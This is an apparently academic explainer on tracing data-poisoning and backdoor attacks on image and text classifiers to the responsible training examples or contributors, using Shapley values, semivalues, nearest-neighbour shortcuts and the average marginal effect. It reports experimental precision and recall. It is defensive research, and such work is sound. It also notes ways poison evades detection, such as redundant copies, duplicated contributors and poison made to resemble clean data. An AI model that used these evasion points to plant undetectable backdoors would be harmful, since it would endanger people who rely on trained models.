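There are many other ways to average marginal contributions. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions for every possible utility function.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $\sum_i \phi_i = U(D) - U(\emptyset)$ | The scores add up to the whole rise in the probability of the attacker's output, from an untrained model to the fully trained one. |
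| Symmetry | If $U(S\cup\{z_i\}) = U(S\cup\{z_j\})$ for every $S$ without $z_i$ and $z_j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$ | Two images with the same effect on every coalition get the same score, whoever supplied them. |
| Null player | If $U(S\cup\{z_i\}) = U(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$ | An image that never changes the probability of the attacker's output gets no blame. |
| Linearity | $\phi_i(aU + bV) = a\,\phi_i(U) + b\,\phi_i(V)$ | An image's score for two attack events together is the sum of its scores for each. |

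In the traffic-sign example, an untrained classifier that assigns equal probability to the three classes would give the stickered stop sign a 0.33 probability of being a speed limit sign. The trained classifier gave it 0.95. The scores of all the training images must therefore add up to the difference, 0.62.

To see why the four axioms determine the formula, suppose the attack works exactly when a coalition contains every member of some set $T$. Examples outside $T$ never affect the outcome, so they get zero by the null player axiom. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry, and efficiency makes each score $1/|T|$. Every utility function is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of all-or-nothing functions like this one, so linearity determines the scores in every other case.

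The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* explains that Shapley needed only three axioms because his version of efficiency also covered null players. Young's 1982 paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* replaced linearity and the null player axiom with a monotonicity condition. Under this condition, if a training example adds at least as much to every coalition with one utility function as with another, its score with the first must be at least as high.

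Efficiency is the axiom that singles out the Shapley value from the semivalues, a family of scores that average marginal contributions with various weights on coalition size. All semivalues satisfy the other three axioms. Ghorbani and Zou left efficiency out of their list and wrongly stated that the other three fix the formula up to a constant factor. Leave-one-out effects, which they reject as inequitable, are also semivalues and satisfy all three. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proposes a semivalue that gives every coalition the same weight. Most of the weight therefore falls on coalitions with about half the data, because most coalitions are about that size.

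### Choosing the utility function

The axioms do not determine what $U$ should measure. Ghorbani and Zou used performance on a held-out test set, so a low score marks data that make the model worse in general. When they corrupted the labels in three datasets, the mislabelled examples were among the lowest-scoring.

Ghorbani and Zou also scored 22 British health centres that had supplied data for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre received a clearly negative score. Across all the centres, older people were more likely to have a diagnosis, and age was the model's strongest predictor. In the Nottingham data, however, healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this mismatch explains the score. If they are right, the centre's data hurt the model even though nobody had tampered with them.

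Test accuracy is a poor choice for finding a backdoor, because the attacker tries to leave it unchanged, and the traffic-sign poison barely lowered it. An investigator should instead use the attack event itself:

$$U(S) = F_S(x_a)_{y_a},$$

the probability that a model trained on $S$ gives the wrong label $y_a$ to the input $x_a$. Lin and colleagues used this kind of utility function for a poisoned test image. The sign of the evidence then changes. With test accuracy, a suspicious example has a low score. With the attacker's output, it has a high one.

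Even with the event fixed, the investigator has to choose a scale for measuring each example's contribution. Suppose one example raises the probability of the attacker's output from 1% to 10%, and another raises it from 60% to 95%. Measured in probability, the second contributes almost four times as much (0.35 against 0.09). Measured by the fall in cross-entropy loss, the first contributes five times as much (2.30 against 0.46). *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows that such a change of scale can reorder Shapley values, even though both scales rank models in the same order. Leave-one-out effects keep their order because each compares a smaller training set with the same full one.

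Very small coalitions cause a different problem. A classifier trained on a single honest speed-limit sign would probably label everything a speed limit, including the stickered stop sign. That honest image would then get some blame in every order where it comes first. An investigator might reasonably exclude models trained on so little data, but must then choose a minimum size. Diehl and Wilson note that OpenDataVal, a widely used software package, ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default.

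They measured how much this choice matters by varying the cutoff from zero to 10% of the data. On a credit dataset, the median person's payout could change by about five times the average payout, and some people's by about 15 times the average. The Banzhaf ranking changed much less because it gives small coalitions little weight. These experiments concerned payment for data that improve a model, so the figures do not carry over directly to attacks, but the Shapley value averages over the same range of coalition sizes in both cases.

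Because training is partly random, $U(S)$ is in practice an average over several runs. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that the resulting score describes a training procedure, whereas people usually want to know about one particular model. The objection also applies to traceback, where the investigator wants to explain what the deployed classifier did. Wang and colleagues instead treat each update in the actual training run as a separate game and add up the scores, which linearity allows. But each game starts from parameters shaped by all the earlier data, so the scores do not show what would have happened if an example had been missing from the start.

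The players can be a network's neurons rather than training examples. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2022) scored the neurons and removed the few responsible for the backdoor.

### An attack with more poison than it needs

Three small games show how the formula treats poisoned and innocent data. In each, a coalition either produces the attacker's output or doesn't, so $U$ is 1 or 0. These are "simple games", which Shapley defined in *Simple Games* (1954) as games where every coalition either wins outright or is powerless.

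In the first game, the attacker plants five poisoned examples and the attack needs any three of them, regardless of the innocent data. Removing one leaves four, so the attack still works and every leave-one-out effect is 0. If the examples are instead added in a random order, the third poisoned example added always changes $U$ from 0 to 1, and no other example changes it. Each of the five is equally likely to be third, so each has a Shapley value of 1/5.

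The subset formula gives the same answer. With only the five poisoned examples as players, adding one of them changes the outcome when exactly two of the other four are present. There are six such pairs, each with weight $\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{6}=\frac{1}{30}$, so each poisoned example has a Shapley value of $6\cdot\frac{1}{30}=\frac{1}{5}$. Innocent examples are null players here, so adding them to the game doesn't change these values.

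Each poisoned example would score 1/5 whether the attack needed one of the five or all of them. The score reflects how many examples share responsibility, but not how many were redundant. The attacker can also lower each example's score by planting more.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network. They trained models on random subsets of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10 and recorded the probability of the wrong label on a poisoned test image. That probability rose from near zero to near one somewhere between 10% and 50% of the full dataset, and adding more data made no difference. Shapley values capture this rise because they include each example's effect on smaller subsets, while leave-one-out effects only measure removal from the full dataset.

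Leave-one-out can also assign too much responsibility. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, describe a game that only the full set of players can win. With five players, each has a leave-one-out effect of 1, so the effects add up to 5, although there is only one success to explain. Each player's Shapley value is again 1/5.

### When the attack also needs innocent data

A poisoned image cannot do much by itself, because a classifier has to learn to recognise signs before a sticker can mislead it. In the second game, the attack needs the innocent data, treated as one block, plus either of two poisoned examples, A and B. These three players can arrive in six orders.

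| Order of arrival | Player that completes the attack |
|---|---|
| Block, A, B | A |
| Block, B, A | B |
| A, block, B | Block |
| B, block, A | Block |
| A, B, block | Block |
| B, A, block | Block |

The block completes the attack in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each poisoned example gets 1/6. An investigator who took the highest score as a sign of guilt would therefore accuse the honest contributors who supplied the block.

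The calculation is correct. The model would not have produced the attacker's output without the block of innocent data, which was harder to replace than either poisoned example. But the Shapley value measures contribution, not fault. Other semivalues have the same problem. Weighting all coalitions equally gives the block 3/4 and each poisoned example 1/4, while leave-one-out gives the block 1 and each poisoned example 0.

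Much of the block's score comes from treating it as a single player. Suppose instead that 1,000 innocent examples are scored separately, and the attack needs any 100 of them plus one of two poisoned examples. If both poisoned examples arrive after the hundredth innocent one, which happens in about 81% of orders, the first poisoned example to arrive completes the attack. Each poisoned example gets half of that, about 0.41. The innocent examples share the remaining 0.19, or about 0.0002 each, so the poisoned ones stand out.

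The innocent data's total score thus falls from 0.67 to 0.19 when the investigator scores the examples individually. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) proposes group versions of the four axioms and proves that the only rule satisfying them is to add up the members' individual scores. By that standard, the block's score of 2/3 is wrong. But individual scores take more computation, and an investigator who wants to know which contributor was responsible may prefer to treat each contributor as one player.

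### Taking the innocent data as given

The third game keeps the same attack but uses the innocent data as a fixed baseline, so every model trains on all of it and only the two poisoned examples are players. Whichever is added first completes the attack, so each gets 1/2 and the innocent data gets no score. This is equivalent to averaging only over the orders in the table that start with the block.

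A fixed baseline matches how people usually assign blame, since an investigator normally takes honest behaviour as given and asks what the attacker changed. It also avoids the odd behaviour of models trained on only a handful of images. However, it gives up the symmetry axiom, because it treats the innocent block differently from the poison. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) examines scores for training data that relax symmetry, an idea that game theorists had already explored.

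In practice, an investigator does not know which data are clean. If poisoned example A is in the baseline, the attack already works before any player joins. B then adds nothing and gets a value of 0, so the investigator clears both. A safe baseline would have to contain only data with a trustworthy history, such as photographs that the model's owner took, and be large enough to train a working classifier.

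### Do the axioms suit an investigation?

Researchers chose these axioms to divide something people want. If the second game described a profitable product, paying two thirds of the profit to the owners of the innocent data would be sensible. When the outcome is an attack, the same division is hard to defend as a judgement of guilt. Whether the axioms suit an investigation therefore depends on how the investigator uses the scores.

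Symmetry and the null player axiom rule out blaming a contributor for their reputation or for an example that had no effect. But they also prevent the score from reflecting intent. Someone who unknowingly copied a poisoned image from the web gets the same score as the attacker who made an equally effective one, and an attacker whose poison never had any effect gets zero. This doesn't matter much for repairing the model, but identifying the attacker requires evidence beyond the scores.

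Efficiency is more controversial among researchers who work on data valuation. *Beta Shapley* (2021) calls it inessential in machine learning, and *DeRDaVa* (2023) argues that the players don't have to divide a model's performance among themselves as they would a profit. *Data Banzhaf* adds that finding bad data requires only a ranking. In the first game, Banzhaf weights give each poisoned example 3/8. The five scores add up to 15/8 rather than 1, so they can't be shares of the blame, but they rank the examples exactly as the Shapley value does.

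If a court had to apportion damages, on the other hand, a fixed total would be useful, since the shares would cover the whole harm without counting any of it twice. But a contributor's share depends on how many others there are. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) proves that if one contributor's data stays fixed while the number of contributors $I$ grows, that contributor's Shapley value shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log I)/I$, provided that utility changes smoothly with the mix of data. By the paper's formula, the score is about 38 times smaller with 1,000 contributors than with 10. A backdoor that switches on abruptly may not meet the smoothness condition, but the same data could still get a score that looks damning among ten contributors and one that is unremarkable among a thousand.

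Requiring the shares to add up to the whole harm can also conflict with protecting the innocent when the evidence is incomplete. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) considers agents that act together and an investigator who is unsure how each one behaved. A method is "Blackstone consistent" if this uncertainty never raises an agent's blame above what it would receive if the facts were known. One such method gives each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence, so the shares may add up to less than the whole harm, which violates efficiency. The same approach would suit traceback, where the investigator can rarely compute the scores exactly.

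Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, calls the case for the other three axioms convincing but says that some people may disagree with linearity. Linearity is convenient for an investigator because it allows events to be scored separately. If the same sticker fools the classifier on 20 photographs, the investigator can score each event and add the results. If two attackers turn out to have caused different events, the investigator can separate the scores again.

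Diehl and Wilson argue that all four axioms make a division fair only if the people affected agree on how to define and score the outcomes. Patients who sell their data could agree on a utility function in advance, but a contributor accused after an attack has not agreed to one. Diehl and Wilson also show that someone computing the scores in bad faith can search a range of defensible utility functions for the one that most favours a chosen group, often with little extra computation. An investigator could use the same search to make a particular contributor look guilty. Scoring the attack event leaves less room for this than scoring general data quality, but the investigator still has to choose the scale, the smallest coalition that counts, the players and the baseline. Fixing those choices before computing any scores would make such a search harder.

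## Do estimated Shapley values find poisoned examples?

Estimated Shapley values can find poisoned examples with few false accusations if the utility function is the attack event. Lin and colleagues tested a close relative of the Shapley value, the average marginal effect (AME), in six experiments. Precision was at least 95% in all six, and recall ranged from 54% to 100%. Most other tests used general accuracy or data quality as the utility, and their scores were far too imprecise to accuse anyone.

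### Sampling random orders

Ghorbani and Zou estimate Shapley values by averaging each example's marginal contribution over a random sample of orders instead of all $n!$. They keep drawing orders until the averages settle. The estimate is unbiased, but each complete order requires as many training runs as there are examples.

They save computation by stopping early. Adding an example usually changes a model less when the training set is already large, so once the utility comes within a set tolerance of $U(D)$, they stop adding examples from that order and count the remaining contributions as zero. They set the tolerance by resampling the test set and measuring how much a single model's score varies. An attack event is only one input and can't be resampled this way, so an investigator would have to measure the variation between repeated trainings instead.

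Early stopping works well when an attack has more poison than it needs. In the earlier game where the attack needs any three of five poisoned examples, the third one comes halfway through the order on average, and nothing after it changes the outcome. Stopping there avoids about half the trainings and introduces no error.

Stopping early can also go wrong because of the very small coalitions discussed earlier. If a model trained on a single clean speed-limit sign happens to score within the tolerance, the order ends after that one example. The clean sign then receives all the blame for that order, and the poisoned images receive none.

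Ghorbani and Zou's second estimator, Gradient Shapley, replaces separate full training runs with a single pass through the data. It starts from random parameters, goes through the examples in random order, and adjusts the model slightly once for each. An example's contribution is the change in performance after its adjustment.

They tested both estimators on the three mislabelled datasets described earlier, using performance on 1,000 separate examples as the utility. The largest had 600 wrong labels among 3,000 emails, and the other two each had 100 among 1,000 images. Inspecting the examples with the lowest estimated Shapley values first found the wrong labels sooner than inspecting by leave-one-out score, which was about as good as random inspection on two of the three models. But randomly flipped labels are easier to detect with this utility than a backdoor is, because they make the model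 worse in general.

### An exact shortcut for nearest-neighbour classifiers

A $K$-nearest-neighbour classifier has no parameters to train. It stores the examples, finds the $K$ most similar to a new input, and reports the share of them that carry each label. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute exact Shapley values for this classifier with little more than sorting the examples. According to *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023), $K$-nearest-neighbour is the only commonly used model with a known efficient way to compute exact Shapley values.

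Their utility is the share of the $K$ neighbours with the correct label. For an attack event, an investigator would put the attacker's label $y_a$ in its place. Number the examples from 1, the nearest to $x_a$, to $N$, the farthest, and let $m_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the label $y_a$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$s_N = \frac{m_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

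The second equation compares two examples that are adjacent in the ranking. Replacing one with the other in a coalition can affect the utility only if fewer than $K$ of the $i-1$ nearer examples are present, since otherwise neither gets a vote. In a random order, the pair's place among those nearer examples is equally likely to be any of $i$ positions, so the chance that fewer than $K$ of them come before the pair is $\min(K,i)/i$. When this happens, the replacement changes the utility by $(m_i - m_{i+1})/K$.

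Suppose $K=1$ and the training set has five images. Their Shapley values for the stickered stop sign are as follows.

| Distance rank | Image | Label | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoned stop sign | Speed limit | 0.45 |
| 2 | Poisoned stop sign | Speed limit | 0.45 |
| 3 | Honest stop sign | Stop | −0.05 |
| 4 | Honest stop sign | Stop | −0.05 |
| 5 | Honest speed-limit sign | Speed limit | 0.20 |

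The values add up to 1, as the efficiency axiom requires. The clean stop signs have negative values because adding one sometimes replaces a wrong answer. The clean speed-limit sign gets 0.20 because it comes first in one out of five orders, when it is the only neighbour available.

The shortcut's weakness is that it explains a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is only a stand-in for the neural network the investigator wants to explain. In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2019) measure similarity with the internal features of a network pretrained on other data, so that the features don't already depend on the examples being scored. But a network that wasn't trained on the attacker's poison probably won't have features that give much weight to a yellow square. It might well place honest stop signs closer to the stickered one than the poisoned images are. If the two pairs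 in the table changed places, the stand-in would not have the backdoor. It would classify the stickered sign as a stop sign, and each poisoned image would score 0.20, the same as the honest speed-limit sign.

The method extends to contributors who each supply several examples, but the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as $K$ grows. The calculation stays easy with $K=1$, because only the nearest example from each contributor can affect the result.

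### How the average marginal effect works

Lin and colleagues work with the real network and the real attack event. Their method resembles a clinical trial with thousands of treatments, in which each training example is a treatment and each trained model is a patient:

1. Draw an inclusion rate $p$ from a short list, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
2. Build a subset by including each training example independently with probability $p$.
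3. Train a model on the subset and record the probability it gives to the attacker's output on the attack event.
4. Repeat many times, then use a regression to work out which examples' presence goes with a high probability.

The AME of example $z_i$ is its marginal contribution averaged over these random subsets,

$$\mathrm{AME}_i = \mathbb{E}_p\,\mathbb{E}_{S\mid p}\big[U(S\cup\{z_i\}) - U(S)\big],$$

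where $S$ contains each of the other examples with probability $p$. Every model provides information about every example at once, whereas each model in a random order mainly tests the example that has just joined.

The regression must weight the different inclusion rates correctly. For each subset and each example, Lin and colleagues enter the number

$$X_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{v}\,p} & \text{if } z_i \text{ is in the subset,}\\[2mm] \dfrac{-1}{\sqrt{v}\,(1-p)} & \text{if it is not,}\end{cases} \qquad v = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\right].$$

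Leaving aside the constant $\sqrt{v}$, an example in a 20% subset counts as 5 and an absent one as −1.25, which average to zero because absence is four times as common. With this coding, the entries for different examples are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The best coefficient for $z_i$ is therefore the average of $X_i$ times the recorded utility $Y$, which works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[X_iY] = \frac{1}{\sqrt v}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathbb{E}(Y\mid z_i \text{ present},p) - \mathbb{E}(Y\mid z_i\text{ absent},p)\big] = \frac{\mathrm{AME}_i}{\sqrt v}.$$

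An ordinary regression needs at least as many trained models as there are examples. Lin and colleagues get by with fewer by assuming that only a small number $k$ of the $N$ examples matter to any one event, which is plausible when an attacker plants 50 images among 50,000. They use the lasso, a regression that adds a penalty for large coefficients:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{m}\Big(y_m - \sum_i \beta_i X_{mi}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|.$$

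Here $y_m$ is the utility recorded for subset $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero, and the number of models required then grows with $k\log N$. A statistical filter then selects which of the remaining examples to flag, while limiting false positives.

### When the average marginal effect is the Shapley value

If $p$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the AME is the third version of the Shapley value given earlier. That version is correct because we can give every example a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and let $p$ be the arrival time of $z_i$. Each other example then arrives earlier with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The random subset is therefore the set of examples that come before $z_i$ in a random order, which is what the definition of the Shapley value uses.

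The formula for subsets gives the same result. The probability that exactly $s$ of the other $n-1$ examples are present is

$$\int_0^1 \binom{n-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{n-1-s}\,dp = \frac{1}{n},$$

so every coalition size gets the same total weight, as it does in the Shapley value.

In practice, Lin and colleagues avoid rates close to 0 or 1, because the entries $1/p$ and $1/(1-p)$ would grow without limit. To estimate Shapley values, they draw $p$ uniformly between a small $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. To find poison, they use short lists of rates, so these scores are semivalues, which need not add up to the whole effect. This matters little to an investigator. Starting the list at 20% also excludes models trained on a handful of images, which can give clean examples falsely high scores.

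### Why one inclusion rate is not enough

In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, Lin and colleagues poisoned 50 of the 50,000 images, and randomly removing up to half the data left the attack intact. Removing half leaves about 25 poisoned images, which were evidently enough. A single image's effect therefore shows only in smaller subsets, and the investigator doesn't know in advance how small they must be.

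Using only $p = 0.5$ makes every subset equally likely, which corresponds to the weights proposed in *Data Banzhaf*. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, this reduced recall from 78.9% to 7.8% with the same number of trained models. The best rate also varied between events in a single poisoned dataset. For one misclassified CIFAR-10 image, a rate of 40% found half of the poison and 60% found none. For another, 60% found twice as much as 40%.

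### Accuracy on poisoned data

In the main experiments, the utility was always the attack event, meaning the probability of the wrong label on one misclassified input. Lin and colleagues averaged over several such inputs for each attack. In half of the experiments they scored sources, such as users or web addresses, instead of individual examples. They trained each model on its subset, either from scratch or by fine-tuning the attacked model. The table gives precision, then recall, in percent.

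| Attack and data | Poisoned | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 4,960 images | 96.1 / 100 | not tested |
| Red square, CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 images | 96.9 / 54.4 | 97.5 / 87.1 |
| Red square, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 49,970 images | 95.3 / 58.8 | 99.0 / 64.8 |
| Wrong labels, EMNIST | 10 of 3,578 users | 100 / 78.9 | not tested |
| Watermark, ImageNet | 5 of 5,025 web sources | not tested | 100 / 78.0 |
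| Added sentence, Amazon reviews | 11 of 1,000 groups of users | not tested | 99.0 / 97.3 |

With 50 poisoned images and models trained from scratch, the method typically finds about 27 of them and wrongly flags one clean image. This is a good result for an investigator who mainly wants to avoid accusing the innocent, but a poor one if the goal is to identify everyone involved. The precision figures exclude events in which the method flagged nothing.

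Selective unlearning had much higher recall in Shan and colleagues' experiments, between 96.8% and 99.9%. But poison made up 10% of the data in their label-changing attacks, compared with 0.1% or less in Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 backdoor attacks. The results don't show which method would do better on the same attack. Lin and colleagues do provide evidence on the small, stealthy backdoors that Shan and colleagues didn't test.

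Recall is lower partly because Lin and colleagues chose a strong penalty to keep false positives rare. Redundancy among the poisoned images probably lowers it too. If 50 images contribute equally to an attack, each has a Shapley value of only about 0.02, and random variation between training runs can easily hide an effect of that size.

The sparse regression contributes much of the precision. Lin and colleagues compared it with subtracting the average utility without each example from the average utility with it, using the same trained models and a threshold that gave equal recall. On the Amazon reviews, precision was 5.6% with subtraction and 97.9% with the lasso, before any further filtering. On the 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it was 28.5% with subtraction and 88.3% with the lasso. Subtraction was more precise only on Poison Frogs, at 100% compared with 84%.

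Lin and colleagues recognise that fine-tuning is a form of approximate unlearning. It has to remove a backdoor the model already has, and a few remaining poisoned images can be enough to preserve it. They therefore used inclusion rates from 50% down to 1% when fine-tuning, but the results were still erratic. With 20 poisoned images and equal numbers of models, recall was 58.8% for models trained from scratch and 0.8% for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning needed six times as many models to reach the 64.8% in the table.

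Lin and colleagues also adapted the method to data with a natural hierarchy. They sorted about 307,000 Amazon reviewers into 308 groups, poisoned the reviews of 15 users in two of the groups, and searched first for suspicious groups and then for users inside them. This search found about 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false positives. Scoring all the users directly, with the same number of trained models, found none.

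### Comparison with other ways of finding the poison

Lin and colleagues compared AME with SCAn, an outlier detector that requires some clean data, and with Representer Points, which multiplies an example's similarity to the attack event, as measured inside the network, by the example's weight in the model. The results are more mixed than their conclusion that AME does at least as well as both.

SCAn had very low precision on both CIFAR-10 backdoors. Its developers had said that it needs at least 50 poisoned examples to work reliably. On EMNIST and ImageNet, where each poisoned source supplied many images, SCAn identified every poisoned source and flagged no clean ones, whereas AME missed about a fifth of the poisoned sources. Representer Points depends heavily on one setting. The best value for each dataset was chosen using knowledge of which data were poisoned, which a real investigator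 would not have. With those values, its precision was 99.9% on the 50 poisoned images, slightly above AME's 96.9% at the same recall, but only 68.9% on the 20 poisoned images, against 95.3% for AME.

AME's advantage was clearest when three attackers poisoned the same dataset, each with 20 images and a trigger in a different position. SCAn put nearly all the poisoned images in one group, along with many clean ones. AME identified the images responsible for each attack event, with 96% to 97% precision and 66% to 90% recall across the three attacks. An outlier detector cannot separate attackers whose images are all equally unusual, but AME can trace each attack, as the traceback problem requires, because it uses the attack event as the utility.

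Another experiment helps explain why leave-one-out methods fail. Influence functions placed only two of 20 poisoned images among the 190 highest-scoring ones. Shan and colleagues' poor results with influence functions could have come from either an inaccurate approximation of leave-one-out effects or redundancy among the poisoned examples. Lin and colleagues therefore measured these effects directly by retraining the model without individual images, including each of the 20 poisoned ones. Many of the poisoned images had effects almost as small as those of clean images, so a more accurate approximation would not have found them either.

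### Shapley estimators on the same attack

Lin and colleagues compared several Shapley estimators on a much smaller problem. They took 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, added a white square to ten of them and labelled those ten as zeros. The model was a logistic regression, which trains quickly. The utility was the attack success rate over a set of test images with the square, so it measured the attack in general rather than one event. The full model's attack success rate was 65.7%.

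Each estimator could use 1,024 utility evaluations. The estimators that assume few examples matter identified the poisoned examples best. KernelSHAP is a regression method originally developed to explain which features of an input drive a prediction. A version that uses the lasso to discard unimportant examples tied with AME for first, and both beat Ghorbani and Zou's random orders, with and without early stopping.

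The budget explains much of this. One complete order of 1,000 examples takes about 1,000 trainings, so plain sampling had barely started. The experiment shows that random orders work poorly when trainings are scarce, but not that they converge to the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues used random orders, with about 4.2 million evaluations, to compute the reference values for judging the estimates' accuracy. With a very large budget, ordinary KernelSHAP came slightly closer to those values than AME did, while the lasso version discarded one of the ten poisoned images and got worse.

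### Scores that do not use the attack event

The nearest-neighbour shortcut can handle far larger datasets, and researchers have tested it on backdoors and similar attacks. But they used accuracy on clean validation data as the utility, so they were measuring general usefulness.

Jia, Wu and colleagues tested estimated Shapley values on watermarks, which are technically similar to backdoors but are planted in the training data by a model's owner to prove ownership later. They used 10,000 MNIST images, of which 10% were watermarks. Scores averaged over the validation set did not separate watermarks well from ordinary images, because ordinary images also score low for many validation inputs. Taking each image's highest score over the validation set worked better, since an ordinary image is useful for at least some inputs and a watermark for almost none. They adopted the maximum after seeing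 the average fail, so its success on this dataset is weaker evidence than a test of a rule fixed beforehand.

Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, ran larger comparisons. Their own method never trains a model on the suspect data. It asks how far the training data as a whole lie from a clean validation set, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total effort needed to rearrange one collection into the other. The effort of matching a training example $(x,y)$ with a validation example $(x',y')$ is

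$$d(x,x') + c\,W\big(\mu_t(\cdot\mid y),\,\mu_v(\cdot\mid y')\big).$$

The first term is the distance between the two images' features. The second is the distance between all training images labelled $y$ and all validation images labelled $y'$, with $c$ setting its importance. An example scores badly if giving it more weight would move the training data further from the clean data. A stickered stop sign labelled as a speed limit should score badly because it doesn't look like clean speed-limit signs.

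LAVA measures data quality. It and the methods compared with it were given 10,000 clean validation examples, but not the attack event. Nearest-neighbour Shapley was the only Shapley estimator in the full-size tests, because sampling random orders and Gradient Shapley would have taken too long. Those two were tested only on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them with a backdoor, where LAVA was faster and better at finding the poisoned images.

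In the main backdoor test, Just and colleagues poisoned 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images by adding a square trigger and changing their labels to "airplane". The 20% of images with the worst LAVA scores included at least 80% of the poisoned ones. Nearest-neighbour Shapley did much worse. In another test, they blended a Hello Kitty picture into 1,764 images from a German traffic sign dataset, about 5% of the data. The 5,000 images with the lowest LAVA scores included all the poisoned ones. Nearest-neighbour Shapley, the second-best method, needed about 11,000 images to include them all.

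The third attack, Poison Frogs, used 50 poisoned images with correct labels. LAVA had to discard 11,000 images to find 40 of them, and the next-best method had to discard about 27,500.

These results are useful for cleaning a dataset, but the precision is very low. Even on the traffic signs, only 35% of LAVA's 5,000 images were poisoned, and 16% of the 11,000 from nearest-neighbour Shapley. On Poison Frogs, LAVA's precision was under 0.4%. Just and colleagues also warn that an attacker could defeat their score by making the poison resemble clean data.

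The comparison used validation accuracy as the utility, so it is not a fair test of Shapley values for traceback. Just and colleagues did not try scoring the attack event instead, although nearest-neighbour Shapley could do this with a single sort.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

There are few recent tests of Shapley-type scores on deliberately poisoned data. *KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) used nearest-neighbour Shapley as a baseline for its own score, which favours examples that resemble a clean reference set more than they resemble the training data. The utility was again accuracy on clean validation data.

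Zhu and colleagues poisoned 3% of a CIFAR-10 training set with BadNets or Poison Frogs. They also poisoned 10% of a collection of news articles, either with an attack whose trigger is a writing style or with one aimed at the fine-tuning data of language models. In all four cases, when they worked through the lowest-scoring examples, they found the poison more slowly with nearest-neighbour Shapley than with their own method. They plotted these results as curves without giving precision or recall, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

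*KAIROS* therefore adds new attacks, including two on text, but it doesn't test whether a Shapley score can explain a particular attack event. *CAVA* (2026) also uses nearest-neighbour Shapley as a baseline, but only to find noisy labels that no attacker planted.

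## What happens when the poison is duplicated or spread across contributors?

When several contributors each supply enough poison to cause an attack, removing any one of them leaves the attack working. An investigator who tests contributors one at a time by exact removal would therefore clear them all. Approximate unlearning and Shapley values can still pick out each culprit, but the signal weakens as the number of culprits grows.

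Suppose ten towns pool their photographs to train the traffic-sign classifier, and two of them, A and B, each slip in 100 photographs of stop signs with stickers on them, labelled as speed limits. Either batch alone is enough to teach the classifier the backdoor. If the investigator retrains without town A's photographs, the classifier still learns the backdoor from town B's, and vice versa. Both towns therefore have a leave-one-out effect of zero, the same as the eight honest towns.

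Shan and colleagues cluster examples by their gradients, which can put both towns' stickered signs in the same group. Camel, the system for contributors who train under encryption, tests one contributor at a time, so it doesn't test the two towns' poison together. Testing contributors separately is a natural choice because Lycklama and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, designed Camel to trace a fault to the responsible party.

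### Why exact removal fails

It might seem that a more accurate unlearning method would help. Rose and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting it would not. Let $L_c(\theta)$ be the average loss on clean data of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $L_p(\theta)$ be its average loss on poisoned data. Suppose that at least one model achieves the lowest possible value of both losses at once. Then for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the models that minimise the loss on the mixture,

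$$\alpha L_c(\theta) + (1-\alpha) L_p(\theta),$$

are exactly the models that minimise both $L_c$ and $L_p$.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let $m_c$ and $m_p$ be the lowest possible losses on clean and poisoned data. No model's loss on the mixture can be below $\alpha m_c + (1-\alpha) m_p$, because neither part can go below its own minimum.
2. A model that is best on both kinds of data reaches this floor, so it minimises the loss on the mixture.
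3. Now take any model that reaches the floor. If its clean loss were above $m_c$, its poisoned loss would have to be below $m_p$ to make up the difference, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a poisoned loss above $m_p$. The model is therefore best on both kinds of data.

The set of best models doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so changing the proportion of poison doesn't change it. If eight towns hold identical clean datasets and two hold identical poisoned ones, removing one poisoned dataset raises the clean share from 8/10 to 8/9, but the best models stay the same and all have the backdoor. If only one town held poison, removing its dataset would raise the clean share to 1. The theorem would no longer apply, and the model couldn't learn the backdoor from the remaining data.

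With exact removal, Shan and colleagues' test would therefore clear every contributor, because a contributor is judged innocent if removing their data leaves the loss unchanged.

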